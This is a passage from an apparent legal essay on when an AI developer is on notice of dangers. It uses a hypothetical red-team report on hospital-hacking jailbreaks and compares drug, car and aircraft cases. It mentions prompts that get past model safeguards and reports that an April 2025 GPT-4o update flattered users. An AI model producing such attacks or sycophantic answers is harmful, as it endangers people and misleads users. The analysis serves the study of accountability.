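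DeMott also distinguishes what someone has reason to know from what they should know. An estate agent sees small piles of sawdust around a building's foundation, recognises them as a sign of termites and looks no further. She has reason to know about the termites, and so does the seller who hired her. If she never visits the building, she has no knowledge to impute to the seller, but he can still be liable if he owed the buyer an inspection and left it to her. Similarly, a red-teamer who gets half of a working attack and then stops has reason to know about the vulnerability. If Alder hired no red-teamers, the patient would have to argue that reasonable care required some.

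Outside testers are the company's agents only if they act on its behalf and under its control. A contractor who follows Alder's test plan on Alder's systems probably qualifies, so her findings may count as notice to Alder even if she leaves them out of her final report. An academic who tests the model on his own initiative is not an agent. Once either of them sends Alder a report, the distinction hardly matters, because the employee who opens it is certainly Alder's agent.

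*Imputation, the Adverse Interest Exception, and the Curious Case of the Restatement* (Loewenstein, 2013) describes an exception for knowledge that an agent acquires through conduct entirely adverse to the principal. If a tester finds a jailbreak and secretly sells it to criminals, Alder may not have notice of it. If she hides it so that the model can ship on time, Alder probably has notice, because it gains from the release.

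English law can reach a similar result in two ways. *Company Officers and Attribution of Knowledge* (1994) describes them as the ordinary law of agency and the "directing mind and will" approach, which treats the people who manage and control a company as the company itself. The second approach would cover Alder's chief executive but not its testers.

### Adding scattered pieces together

Sometimes no single employee knows enough to see the danger. Suppose one Alder tester knows that a certain prompt gets past the safeguards, an engineer knows that the model can disable bedside monitors in a simulation, and a support worker knows that a user keeps asking about one hospital's network. None of them has spoken to the others.

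The main authority for adding such pieces together is *United States v. Bank of New England*, a 1987 criminal case. A customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by cashing several cheques at once, and the bank failed to report the withdrawals to the government. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was "the sum of the knowledge of all of the employees", so if three employees each knew part of the reporting rule, the bank knew all of it. The bank objected that this invited the jury to convict it for "negligently maintaining a poor communications network". The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, approved the instruction as necessary because large companies divide knowledge among their staff.

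The D.C. Circuit (2010) refused to apply the same idea to the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that knowingly submit false claims to the federal government. SAIC, a contractor advising the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling radioactive material, had promised the commission that it had no conflicts of interest, but it was also working for companies involved in such recycling. The trial judge had let the jury pool what all of SAIC's employees knew. The appeals court rejected this because a jury could then find that the company had knowingly made a false claim when its employees had merely failed to communicate. It added that a plaintiff may be able to prove deliberate ignorance or recklessness if a company's structure prevented it from learning the truth.

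Lawyers disagree about how far courts have accepted the doctrine of pooled knowledge. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* describes it as widely adopted but seldom used. Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026), in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, write that acceptance has been far from universal, particularly in civil cases, and that courts have generally refused to find wrongful intent by combining pieces of knowledge that were each innocent. They also point out that the Bank of New England case did not really depend on pooling. One head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and deliberately failed to report one because the man was "a good customer".

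Alder's patient can mostly avoid this dispute because she is suing in negligence. She doesn't have to prove that Alder knew all three facts, only that a reasonable company would have put them together. The bank complained that a jury might convict it for bad internal communications, but a negligence plaintiff would try to prove just that. If a shared incident log would have brought the three facts together, Alder would need a good reason for not having one. Pooling matters much more if she wants punitive damages, which depend on a culpable state of mind.

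### What makes a warning strong

A warning matters to breach if it should have changed a reasonable company's estimate of the risk or its choice of precautions. The table ranks five features of a warning by how much they usually help it meet that test.

| Feature | Weak warning | Strong warning | What it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | "Someone could misuse this model" | "This prompt produces code that disables bedside monitors" | P, and which precaution to take |
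| Reproducibility | One success that nobody could repeat | Two testers succeeded nine times out of ten | P |
| Severity | Users may get rude answers | Patients may die | L |
| Time left | An hour before the attack | Three months before the attack | Whether any precaution was possible |
| Recipient | A support worker | The executive who approves releases | Mainly punitive damages |

Specificity is usually the most important feature of a warning because a company that receives a vague one may not know what to fix. But a very severe danger can justify investigating even a vague warning, and if a warning arrives too late for anyone to act, its other features don't matter.

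Suppose Alder's reasonable estimate of the hospital risk was 0.2% before it received a specific, repeatable warning. If such warnings are five times as common for models that attackers go on to use against hospitals as for other models, the estimate should rise to about 1%. That is above the 0.4% at which the $2 million filter becomes worth buying. A vague complaint that every developer receives about every model should leave the estimate at 0.2%.

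Red-team findings are usually the strongest warnings because they are specific, dated and written by people whose job is to find failures. Staff dissent varies more. An engineer's message that she is uncomfortable with the release gives Alder notice of little beyond her discomfort, but a message that the safeguards fail whenever a request is in Polish gives it notice of a defect that someone could check in ten minutes. Alder should then check it or record why it didn't.

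A single user complaint is weak evidence of notice, since many complaints are mistaken or leave out what the user typed, but a pattern of complaints can be strong evidence. If fifty people report the same jailbreak, they may all have copied it from one website. Their reports then count as only one warning that the flaw exists, though all fifty are evidence that it is spreading. Because complaints arrive after release, they mostly bear on whether Alder should have restricted or withdrawn the model.

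Published research can count as notice even if nobody at the company read it. Under Judge Wisdom's rule in the asbestos case, courts presume that a manufacturer knows what scientific research has shown. Alder would argue that a paper about a competitor's model gave it no notice about its own. That argument is reasonable if the attack depended on a peculiarity of the competitor's model, but not if the paper showed that the attack worked on several models.

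Executives are senior enough to make company policy, but their public statements are usually too general to identify a precaution. If Alder's chief executive tells a conference that AI models may soon shut down hospitals, the company can hardly call such an attack unforeseeable, but her speech does little to show that the filter was worth $2 million. The speech would hurt Alder more if it was about the company's next model and she gave it in the same month that the internal assessment rated the danger "low". Her exact words matter because she might have been describing the whole industry or models several years away.

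### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The excessively flattering version of GPT-4o is an example of a weak warning that turned out to be right. The main account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the company finished releasing the update. Sycophancy here means trying to please the user, including by validating doubts, fuelling anger or encouraging impulsive acts. OpenAI acknowledged that this can raise safety concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

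The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the GPT-4o update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody in that round of testing explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

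OpenAI chose the good measurements over the testers' impressions and released the update. It later called this "the wrong call". The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

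The software developer Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and user trials over the experts. But the experts' warning was poor notice, because they didn't identify the problem, suggest that anyone might get hurt, or describe a failure that someone else could reproduce. In its favour, the warning came from experienced people before the release, and the company considered it when deciding whether to go ahead.

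The warning looks stronger alongside what else OpenAI knew. A developer that has discussed a hazard, has no test for it and hears from its own experts that something is wrong could reasonably wait a few days and build a test. Delaying a routine update does little harm. A plaintiff injured that weekend would have a respectable argument on breach, if she could prove that the flattery caused her injury. She would have much more trouble proving conscious disregard, because on OpenAI's account the people who approved the update believed the favourable results. But OpenAI wrote that account, including its description of the testers' doubts, after it knew how the release had ended.

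OpenAI also promised to block future releases because of qualitative warnings, even when the measurements look good. If it later overrode such a warning, a plaintiff could cite that promise as evidence of what the company itself thought reasonable.

### One red-team report, read by both sides

Suppose four weeks before Alder releases its model, its red team tries 400 prompts to get help breaking into a hospital network. Twelve of them produce harmful outputs. Engineers train the model to refuse such requests and run the same 400 prompts again, and three still work. A product manager then writes a one-page launch memo rating the remaining risk "low".

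| In the file | How Alder would read it | How the patient would read it |
|---|---|---|
| 400 attempts | A serious search for failures | Far fewer attempts than attackers will make |
| 12 harmful outputs | A 3% failure rate under deliberate attack, honestly recorded | Proof that Alder knew of the danger before release |
| 3 left after the fix | Alder removed three-quarters of the failures | Alder released a model with three known holes |
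| "Low" | A judgement by people who had seen the results | A word with no number or reasons behind it |

The remaining failure rate is 3 in 400, or 0.75%, but the engineers measured it on the same prompts that had exposed the problem, and those weren't a random sample of attacks. With 400 new prompts, the failure rate might have been closer to the original 3%. Even if a random sample had produced the same result, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.2%.

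Estimating the probability of harm requires an accurate failure rate, the number of attempts, and the share of harmful outputs that lead to harm. Suppose twenty attackers a year each try ten prompts. At a failure rate of 0.75%, their 200 attempts would produce 1.5 harmful outputs on average. If one harmful output in fifty leads to a successful attack on a hospital, the annual risk is about 3%, and Alder should have bought the filter. If only one in a thousand does, the risk is about 0.15%, and the filter was not worth its price. The product manager's "low" could describe either risk, so the case depends on what else Alder did with the three outputs.

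In the version most favourable to Alder, a security engineer ran all three outputs against a simulated hospital network and none of them worked. The product manager recorded this in the memo, and Alder set a monitoring threshold in case attackers did better. The report is then good evidence of diligence, even if someone later got one of the outputs to work.

Now suppose that nobody tested the outputs. The head of safety received the report, so Alder had notice that three prompts still got past its safeguards. Testing the outputs would have taken an afternoon. A jury could find that a reasonable developer would have tested them, discovered that the code worked and bought the filter. The patient would not have to show that anyone at Alder acted in bad faith.

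In the worst version, the engineer found that two of the three outputs shut down the simulated hospital every time. The vice-president in charge of releases read this and learned that the filter would take two weeks to install. He told the product manager to change "high" to "low" because he had already announced the release date. His conduct could support punitive damages, although the rules vary by state.

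California's requirements for punitive damages are fairly demanding. Under *Civil Code section 3294*, an officer, director or managing agent of the company must have been responsible for the conscious disregard. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3946. Punitive Damages* (2023), a standard jury instruction, requires clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than more likely than not. For malice based on conscious disregard, the conduct must be despicable, and the person responsible must have been aware of its "probable dangerous consequences" and deliberately failed to avoid them. A managing agent is someone whose decisions ultimately determine corporate policy.

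The vice-president probably qualifies. Alder would argue that an attack with a 3% chance of happening is not a probable consequence. The patient would reply that the vice-president knew the prompts worked every time, so the model would probably be dangerous in an attacker's hands. The altered memo strengthens her argument, because he had no reason to change the rating unless he understood what "high" meant.

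The patient may have the report but no email proving that the vice-president read it. A California appeals court faced a similar gap in the evidence in *Romo v. Ford Motor Co*, in which a 1978 Ford Bronco rolled over, its roof collapsed and three members of a family died. A former Ford executive testified that he was fairly confident the truck division had never told top management about the risk. The court still upheld the finding of malice in 2002, because jurors could infer that executives who set policy within the division knew what Ford's safety engineers had concluded. After the US Supreme Court sent the case back, the appeals court reduced the punitive award to about $23.7 million.

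Such an inference needs evidence about how the company makes decisions. Horvitz & Levy's *Court of Appeal vacates $15 million punitive damages award in asbestos-injury case* (2021) describes a suit against J-M Manufacturing, which had sold pipes containing asbestos. The plaintiffs lost their punitive damages because they treated the company as a single wrongdoer and offered no evidence about its management structure. An AI developer's safety framework may provide that kind of evidence. If Alder's framework requires the vice-president to review red-team results before every release, he will have trouble explaining why he never saw these results.

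### Getting a warning before the jury

Courts normally exclude hearsay, meaning out-of-court statements offered as evidence that their contents are true. The rule seldom keeps out a company's own documents, because federal Rule 801 lets a plaintiff use a defendant's statements against it. These include statements an employee made while employed there about matters within the scope of the job. Lawyers often call such statements admissions, even when nobody admitted fault. The launch memo and the head of safety's emails would count as Alder's statements even if the chief executive disagreed with them.

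Warnings from outsiders are admissible for a narrower purpose. If an academic emailed Alder that a certain prompt defeated its safeguards, the email is hearsay if offered to prove that the prompt worked, but not if offered to prove that Alder was warned, because Alder received the warning whether or not the academic was right. The judge can tell jurors to consider the email only as evidence of notice. Jurors may find that hard to do, so the judge can exclude the email if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as evidence. The patient would need other proof that the prompt worked, such as testimony from an expert who had tested it.

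Under Rule 407 of the *Federal Rules of Evidence*, a plaintiff can't prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning by showing that a company later took a measure that would have made the injury less likely. The usual justification is that companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs. The patient therefore can't argue that Alder must have been careless because it installed the filter a week after the attack. If Alder claims that nobody could have built such a filter in time, she can use the installation to show that it was feasible. Alder can prevent this by conceding that the filter was feasible.

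The rule covers only fixes made after the injury. If Alder had installed a partial filter in the third month after release, the patient, who was injured in the seventh, could tell the jury about it. Developers update their models so often that they may fix a flaw after it has hurt someone but before they learn of the injury. Some courts exclude evidence of these fixes too.

Courts also disagree about what counts as a measure, and many admit an investigation into an accident while excluding the repairs that followed. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update describes both an investigation and a repair. In a suit over an injury on the update's first weekend, Rule 407 would probably bar the plaintiff from using the rollback to prove negligence. The company's description of what its testers noticed before the release would be much harder to exclude. Some states have their own versions of the rule.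 *Rule 407 Texas Rules of Evidence* expressly allows a plaintiff to prove a defect with the manufacturer's written notice of it to a purchaser, which could cover some security notices developers send to customers.

### Can lawyers keep a red-team report confidential?

Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke write in *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems* that lawyers increasingly take part in red teaming themselves. The law firm ZwillGen (2024) advertises in an article that lawyers and data scientists can test a client's model "under legal privilege". A developer might hope that privilege would keep a bad report from ever reaching a jury.

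Two protections could apply. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. Work-product protection covers material that a party or its representatives prepare because they expect litigation. This second protection is weaker because a court can order a company to hand over the factual parts if the other side has a substantial need for them and can't get the equivalent without undue hardship.

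Neither protection fits routine red teaming well. Alder tests every model before release to find out whether it is safe to sell, and would do so even if nobody ever sued. Courts often deny work-product protection to a document that a company would have produced in much the same form anyway, and copying a lawyer into the emails doesn't turn an engineering report into legal advice. Alder has a better argument for confidentiality if its lawyers commission a separate test after the hospital threatens to sue, or if they ask a tester to explain the results so that they can advise Alder on liability.

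Privilege also protects communications but not the facts in them, as the Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). Even if Alder could withhold the report, the patient's lawyers could ask the testers under oath whether any of the 400 prompts worked. A developer that uses such a report to prove its diligence will usually have to give up the privilege. If Alder tells the jury that its engineers removed nine of the twelve failures, a judge is unlikely to let it withhold the other three.

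### Hundreds of warnings, one of which came true

Alder could fairly object that it receives hundreds of warnings a year and the jury will hear about only one. A warning that looked unremarkable among six hundred others will seem prescient when the patient's lawyer shows it to the jury by itself. This is hindsight bias again, made worse because the lawyer chooses which warning the jury sees.

The objection is a good reason to show the jury all the warnings, but it doesn't excuse ignoring them. Suppose Alder receives 600 warnings a year, and on average one of them precedes a $500 million attack. Investigating all of them at $5,000 each would cost $3 million, which is easily worth it. Buying a $2 million filter in response to each would cost $1.2 billion, more than the attack would. A reasonable company would therefore investigate every warning and act on only some.

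Whether Alder should have acted on this warning depends on which others it resembled at the time. The filter is worth its price if a warning has more than a 0.4% chance, or one in 250, of coming true. If twenty of the 600 warnings were specific, repeatable and severe, and the yearly attack usually comes from that group, each of the twenty has about a one in twenty chance, and Alder should have bought the filter for a warning like those. If the attack usually comes from the other 580, each of them has less than a one in 500 chance, and Alder was probably right not to buy it for one of those. A real company would have only rough estimates of these rates, but it could still sort its warnings into such groups.

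Alder can defend itself by producing its log of warnings, with the date of each warning, the result of each investigation and the reason for each decision. If the log shows that nobody read most of the warnings, their large number is no defence, because Alder chose how many people to assign to read them. If it shows that Alder fixed nineteen of the twenty serious problems and misjudged the last, a jury might still find negligence, but it would have little basis for finding conscious disregard.

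## What do drug and product cases show about companies that misjudged their own risks?

Companies in other industries have had to defend low estimates of their own risks in court. Merck, which made the painkiller Vioxx, is the closest match for an AI developer, because it had an alarming test result and a plausible reason to discount it. Drug cases also provide the most developed rules on which risks a company should have known about.

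### Who has to prove what was knowable

Carol Ann Feldman's teeth are grey because her father, a doctor, gave her an antibiotic when she was small. He said the drug was Declomycin and that he prescribed it about seven or more times between 1960 and the end of 1963. Its maker, Lederle Laboratories, added a warning about stained teeth to Declomycin's literature only in December 1963, and argued that nobody had known of the side effect in time to warn of it sooner. A 1959 article had reported dark stains in 40 of 50 children who took drugs from the same family, but those children had cystic fibrosis and received massive doses.

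In *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), the jury sided with Lederle, but the New Jersey Supreme Court ordered a new trial. Justice Schreiber wrote for the court that complaints from a substantial number of doctors or patients can be enough to give a company constructive knowledge of a risk, and that the company can't wait for definitive studies.

In a negligence case, the plaintiff must show that the company should have known of the danger. In a strict liability case over a missing warning, Schreiber instead made the company prove that information about the danger was not reasonably obtainable, because the company is the expert and often does its own testing. This rule would help Alder's patient most when nobody can say what a careful test would have found. But she could use it only if the court treated the model as a product, and she would have to explain whom a warning would have helped,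 since the attacker would have ignored it.

The trial judge also erred by asking only what Lederle should have known in 1960. Feldman kept taking the drug for three years, and in November 1962 Lederle itself proposed a warning for all its drugs of this type. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) replied that there was practically no clinical evidence against Declomycin, so Lederle left the warning off that drug's label until more reports came in. Schreiber still thought the evidence was overwhelming that Lederle knew of the danger by the end of 1962, and his reasoning implies that a regulator's doubts don't settle what a company knew.

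California uses a similar rule but gives even less weight to the company's own judgement. Wilma Carlin said that the sleeping pill Halcion had injured her, and its maker, Upjohn, wanted the courts to apply ordinary negligence. Justice Mosk (1996) refused in *Carlin v. Superior Court (Upjohn Co.)*. He accepted that a company might escape liability in negligence if its own tests contradicted those of other scientists and it reasonably decided, based on its tests, that no warning was necessary. Under strict liability, the same company has to warn of any risk that scientists knew of, or could have known of, at the time.

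A sincere forecast based on Alder's own tests therefore helps its defense somewhat in a negligence case but very little under *Carlin*. Under the limits Mosk placed on the rule, a company need not warn of purely speculative risks, because doctors warned about everything will stop paying attention. It can also defend itself by showing that it gave the FDA all the data and the agency refused to allow the warning, but Alder has no equivalent agency to ask.

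Sometimes a drug is too dangerous to sell with any warning. Catherine Lance took the diet drug Redux for several months in 1997 and died in 2004 of a lung disease that the drug's label mentioned in bold type. The maker, Wyeth, argued that a drug company could be liable only for impurities or poor warnings. The Pennsylvania court in *Lance v. Wyeth* (Saylor, 2014), the decision that Ramakrishnan relies on, described a single duty that ranges from giving a warning, to giving a stronger one, to not selling the drug at all.

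The *Lance* decision only allowed the claim to go forward. Wyeth withdrew Redux in September 1997, a month after the FDA rejected a petition to remove it from the market. Justice Saylor denied that the withdrawal showed what Wyeth had known earlier. The company might have taken sufficient care and then received new information, or it might have withdrawn a usable drug as a precaution. An AI developer that withdraws a model after an attack could make the same argument.

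### What Merck knew about Vioxx

Merck designed Vioxx in the 1990s to relieve pain without causing the stomach bleeding that kills some people who take older painkillers. The drug blocks COX-2, an enzyme involved in pain and inflammation, but not a related enzyme that protects the stomach. Chesler (2015) gives the history in detail in *In re Merck & Co., Inc. Securities, Derivative & “ERISA” Litigation*, though he was deciding whether Merck had misled its investors, not whether it had taken reasonable care of patients.

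The first warning about Vioxx came in 1997, from a two-week trial of its effects on the kidneys. The drug appeared to reduce a substance that prevents blood clots without reducing one that promotes them. Garret FitzGerald, a consultant who led the trial, suggested that Vioxx might cause clots in people already prone to them, and clots can cause heart attacks. He later testified that this was "conjecture and open to interpretation" without a trial comparing Vioxx with a placebo.

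In February 1998, Merck scientist Douglas Watson compared the rate of heart and circulation problems among everyone in the company's Vioxx trials with the rate among people taking placebos in trials of two other Merck drugs. The overall rates looked normal. Women in the Vioxx trials had more than twice the rate of the comparison group, a statistically significant difference, but Watson thought that some of the comparison group had an unusually low rate. He recommended continuing the trials unchanged and making a proper comparison once Merck could see what each participant had taken.

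When Merck's outside advisers met that May, they told it to investigate the clotting idea and to collect heart data systematically, but they also wanted Vioxx on sale as soon as feasible because it would save people from serious stomach damage. Merck then gave the FDA data from 60 trials involving 10,000 people and reported that clots were about as common with Vioxx as with a placebo or another painkiller. The FDA approved the drug in May 1999.

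A much larger trial called VIGOR was already under way. Doctors in 22 countries gave 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis either Vioxx (rofecoxib), at twice the highest dose the FDA had approved for long-term use, or an older painkiller called naproxen. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000) reported the results.

| Result in VIGOR | Vioxx | Naproxen |
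|---|---|---|
| Ulcers, bleeding and similar events per 100 patient-years | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| The most serious of these per 100 patient-years | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Heart attacks behind the published percentages | 17 | 4 |
| Heart attacks including three that the article left out | 20 | 4 |
| Deaths from heart and circulation problems | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The stomach results were as good as Merck had hoped, and the heart attacks did not surprise anyone who remembered the concerns from 1997. Edward Scolnick, a Merck scientist, saw the figures on 9 March 2000 and emailed colleagues that day that the effect was "mechanism based as we worried it was". Alise Reicin, another Merck scientist who saw them, also thought at first that Vioxx had caused the difference in heart attacks.

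Within days they had another possible explanation, that naproxen prevented heart attacks, as aspirin does. VIGOR couldn't rule this out because it had no placebo group. Merck's scientists reviewed their other trials, including two Alzheimer's trials with placebo groups, and according to Merck found no sign that Vioxx was raising the rate. Reicin searched for studies of whether similar painkillers protected the heart and found only one. At a meeting that month Scolnick said he couldn't tell which drug was responsible.

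Merck's press release was less balanced. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Reynolds* (2010), Merck announced the heart-attack figures but described them as consistent with naproxen's ability to stop blood cells clumping together, while admitting that nobody had observed such a benefit from naproxen before. In September 2001 the FDA wrote to Merck that this explanation was possible, but that the company's marketing had presented it selectively and had not adequately acknowledged that Vioxx might cause clots. Merck added the VIGOR heart data to the label in April 2002.

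The answer came from a trial in which Merck was testing whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon. This time, the other patients took a placebo. *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* reports that 46 patients on Vioxx had clots or similar events, compared with 26 on the placebo. The safety board recommended stopping the trial, and Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004 (Nissen, 2006, *ADAPT*).

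### Was Merck's explanation reasonable when it was made?

A simple calculation shows how much Merck was asking of naproxen. If Vioxx was harmless, and people on naproxen had only a fifth as many heart attacks, then naproxen must have been preventing

1 − 1/5 = 80%

of the heart attacks they would otherwise have had. Aspirin had prevented 44% of first heart attacks in the best-known trial of it, among American doctors. So naproxen would have had to be almost twice as good as aspirin, without anyone having noticed.

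But VIGOR recorded only 24 heart attacks, so the true ratio could plausibly have been as low as 1.7 rather than 5. At 1.7, naproxen would have needed to prevent only about 40% of heart attacks to explain the difference, close to the figure for aspirin. The trial made Merck's explanation look unlikely but did not rule it out.

If naproxen explained the result, patients on Vioxx should have had heart attacks at about the normal rate. Mukherjee (2001) and two colleagues compared them with the placebo groups of aspirin trials and found a significantly higher rate on Vioxx. This was evidence against Merck's explanation, but it was not decisive, because the Vioxx patients had rheumatoid arthritis, which itself raises the risk of heart attacks. The researchers called for a trial designed to measure the risk to the heart.

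The strongest evidence against Merck appeared after the withdrawal. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib (2004)* combined trials in patients with arthritis and similar conditions. By the end of 2000, patients on Vioxx had suffered 2.3 times as many heart attacks as patients on a placebo or another painkiller, and the excess did not clearly differ between trials that used a placebo and those that used another painkiller. Studies of ordinary patients suggested that naproxen reduced heart attacks by about 14%, far too little to explain the VIGOR results. The paper concluded that Vioxx should have been withdrawn several years earlier.

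Hindsight weakens this analysis somewhat. Its researchers knew the answer when they began, and several of the naproxen studies did not exist in 2000. They also left out the Alzheimer's trials that had reassured Merck. But anyone could have combined the arthritis trials at the time, and Merck was best placed to do it. A careful company with a worrying result would be expected to combine its own data.

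Merck's explanation was therefore reasonable as one of two possibilities in March 2000. It was not a good enough reason to stop worrying. Suppose Merck had thought its explanation 75% likely to be right. VIGOR showed about six extra heart attacks for every 1,000 patients who took Vioxx for a year, so the expected number was still

25% × 6 = 1.5 per 1,000 patient-years

or 1,500 in a million. The real figure for ordinary patients might have been lower, since most took smaller doses. Against that, Vioxx prevented about eight of the most serious stomach events per 1,000 patient-years, which is a strong argument for keeping it available to people with bad stomachs and healthy hearts. It is no argument against a prominent warning, which would have cost Merck some sales, or against a trial aimed at the question.

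The order of events also looks bad for Merck. In 1998 Watson attributed an unwelcome result to an unusually low rate in the comparison group, and in 2000 Merck explained another in much the same way. Either explanation could be right by itself. But a company that examines bad results until it finds an innocent cause, and accepts good results without question, has the same kind of bias as Alder's managers, who reviewed only the high estimates. A plaintiff would want to know whether Merck ever searched as hard for flaws in its reassuring trials.

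AI developers have many opportunities to reason like this. If a model breaks into a simulated hospital, the developer can say the simulation was too easy. If it helps a tester with a dangerous task, the developer can say the tester was unusually skilled. These explanations are often correct, but the developer should check them before relying on them, which it can usually do by building a harder simulation or hiring a less skilled tester.

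### The missing heart attacks, the verdicts and the settlement

Five years after VIGOR appeared, the editors of the journal that had published it accused its authors of leaving out heart attacks in three patients on Vioxx (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005, *Expression of Concern*). A Merck memo dated July 2000 showed that at least two authors had known about them more than four months before publication. Including the three heart attacks raised the relative risk from 4.25 to 5. Leaving them out also supported the misleading conclusion that only patients who should already have been taking aspirin were in danger.

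Merck replied that the three heart attacks came after the trial's pre-specified cut-off date, according to the Canadian journal CMAJ. ABC News' *Doctors Upset Over Latest Vioxx Revelation* quotes a company statement that it had told the FDA about them in 2000. A fixed cut-off normally protects a trial against bias, because nobody can stop counting at a convenient moment. But the editors later objected that the trial stopped counting heart attacks about a month before it stopped counting stomach events, and that the article had not mentioned the difference.

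The juries disagreed. In August 2005 a Texas jury awarded $253 million to the widow of a man who died while taking Vioxx. A state cap on punitive damages would have reduced this to about $26 million, and in 2008 an appeals court threw out the whole award for lack of evidence that a clot from Vioxx had killed him. In New Jersey, Frederick Humeston, a postal worker, lost his case in November 2005. The judge ordered a new trial after the editors disclosed the missing heart attacks, and in 2007 a second jury awarded him $47.5 million, more than half of it punitive.

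Merck won most of the cases that reached a verdict, often because plaintiffs couldn't prove that Vioxx, rather than age, smoking or chance, had caused a particular heart attack. But in November 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the roughly 27,000 lawsuits, without admitting fault. To qualify for payment, claimants had to show that they had suffered a heart attack or stroke and had taken Vioxx shortly beforehand.

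No court ever ruled generally on whether Merck's explanation had been reasonable. Chesler let part of the investors' case continue, and Merck later settled that too, for $830 million. An AI developer could likewise have a respectable defence on causation in each case but face too many cases to fight.

### The Ford Pinto

In May 1972 a nearly new Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and another car hit it from behind at between 28 and 37 miles an hour. The Pinto caught fire. The driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns, and her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, was severely burned but survived.

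Ford had good reason to expect this kind of accident. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeals court described crash tests in which impacts at about 21 miles an hour punctured the fuel tank or tore off its filler pipe, while modified cars did better. The evidence suggested that changes costing $15.30 per car would have protected the tank in a collision at 34 to 38 miles an hour. A 1971 internal report recommended delaying one group of tank protections, which cost $4 to $8 per car, from 1974 to 1976 to save $20.9 million across several models.

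The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and the appeals court upheld the reduced award. It held that a jury could find conscious disregard when a company knew of a serious danger, could have fixed it cheaply and decided to save the money instead. In 1980, however, an Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over another Pinto fire.

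Most people who have heard of the case remember a different document. In 1973 two Ford employees estimated the costs and benefits of a proposed federal rule on fuel leaks. They put the benefit at

(180 deaths × $200,000) + (180 burn injuries × $67,000) + (2,100 burned vehicles × $700) ≈ $49.5 million

and the cost at $11 for each of 12.5 million vehicles, or about $137 million. In the popular story, Ford used this sum to decide that it would be cheaper to let Pinto drivers burn than to fix the car.

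The law professor Gary Schwartz corrected that story in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). Ford's staff wrote the memo for the federal regulator, which had supplied the $200,000 value for a life. The memo covered cars and light trucks generally, not the Pinto specifically, and it concerned fuel leaks in rollovers, not rear-end collisions. The *Grimshaw* jury never saw it. Schwartz also found that the Pinto was about as safe overall as other small cars of its time, though its record in rear-end fires was worse.

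Schwartz did not clear Ford completely, because the crash tests and the decision to save money on the tank were real. But he pointed out that companies are supposed to compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent under negligence law, and that juries are appalled to find that a company has done so. An AI developer that records a decision to skip a filter because it would cost more than the expected harm should expect a plaintiff to read that record to the jury.

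The memo also shows that a forecast can be wrong about the size of a loss rather than its probability. It valued a serious burn at $67,000, but the jury valued Grimshaw's at $2.5 million. At the jury's figure, the 180 burn injuries alone would have come to $450 million, over three times the cost of the precaution. A developer that correctly estimates the chance of a hospital attack can still undervalue the resulting brain damage and so leave out a filter it should have bought.

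### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing made a mistaken assumption about people. Its 737 MAX airliner had a program called MCAS that pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated the plane was pitching up too steeply. False readings from a single sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and on another in Ethiopia in March 2019. The pilots lost control, and the crashes killed 346 people.

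Before the plane entered service, Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds, so it rated the failure in normal flight as "major", meaning that the failure would make the crew's work harder but should not destroy the plane. The rating mattered because regulators expect a different level of reliability for each category.

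| Rating of a failure | How often it may happen, roughly |
|---|---|
| Major | Once in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | Once in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | Once in a billion flight hours |

If pilots took too long to react, the same failure could be catastrophic and would have to be 10,000 times rarer. A system that relied on one sensor could not have met that standard, so whether Boeing had to add a second source of information depended on a few seconds of assumed reaction time.

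Boeing had evidence that the assumption was wrong. A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had described the result as catastrophic. Boeing later increased how far the program could move the tail at a time, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. The pilots on the two flights had to work out what was happening while dealing with several warnings at once.

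After the first crash, staff at the Federal Aviation Administration estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In the meantime, it relied on a reminder to pilots about the emergency procedure, even though the crew in the first crash had failed to respond in time. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

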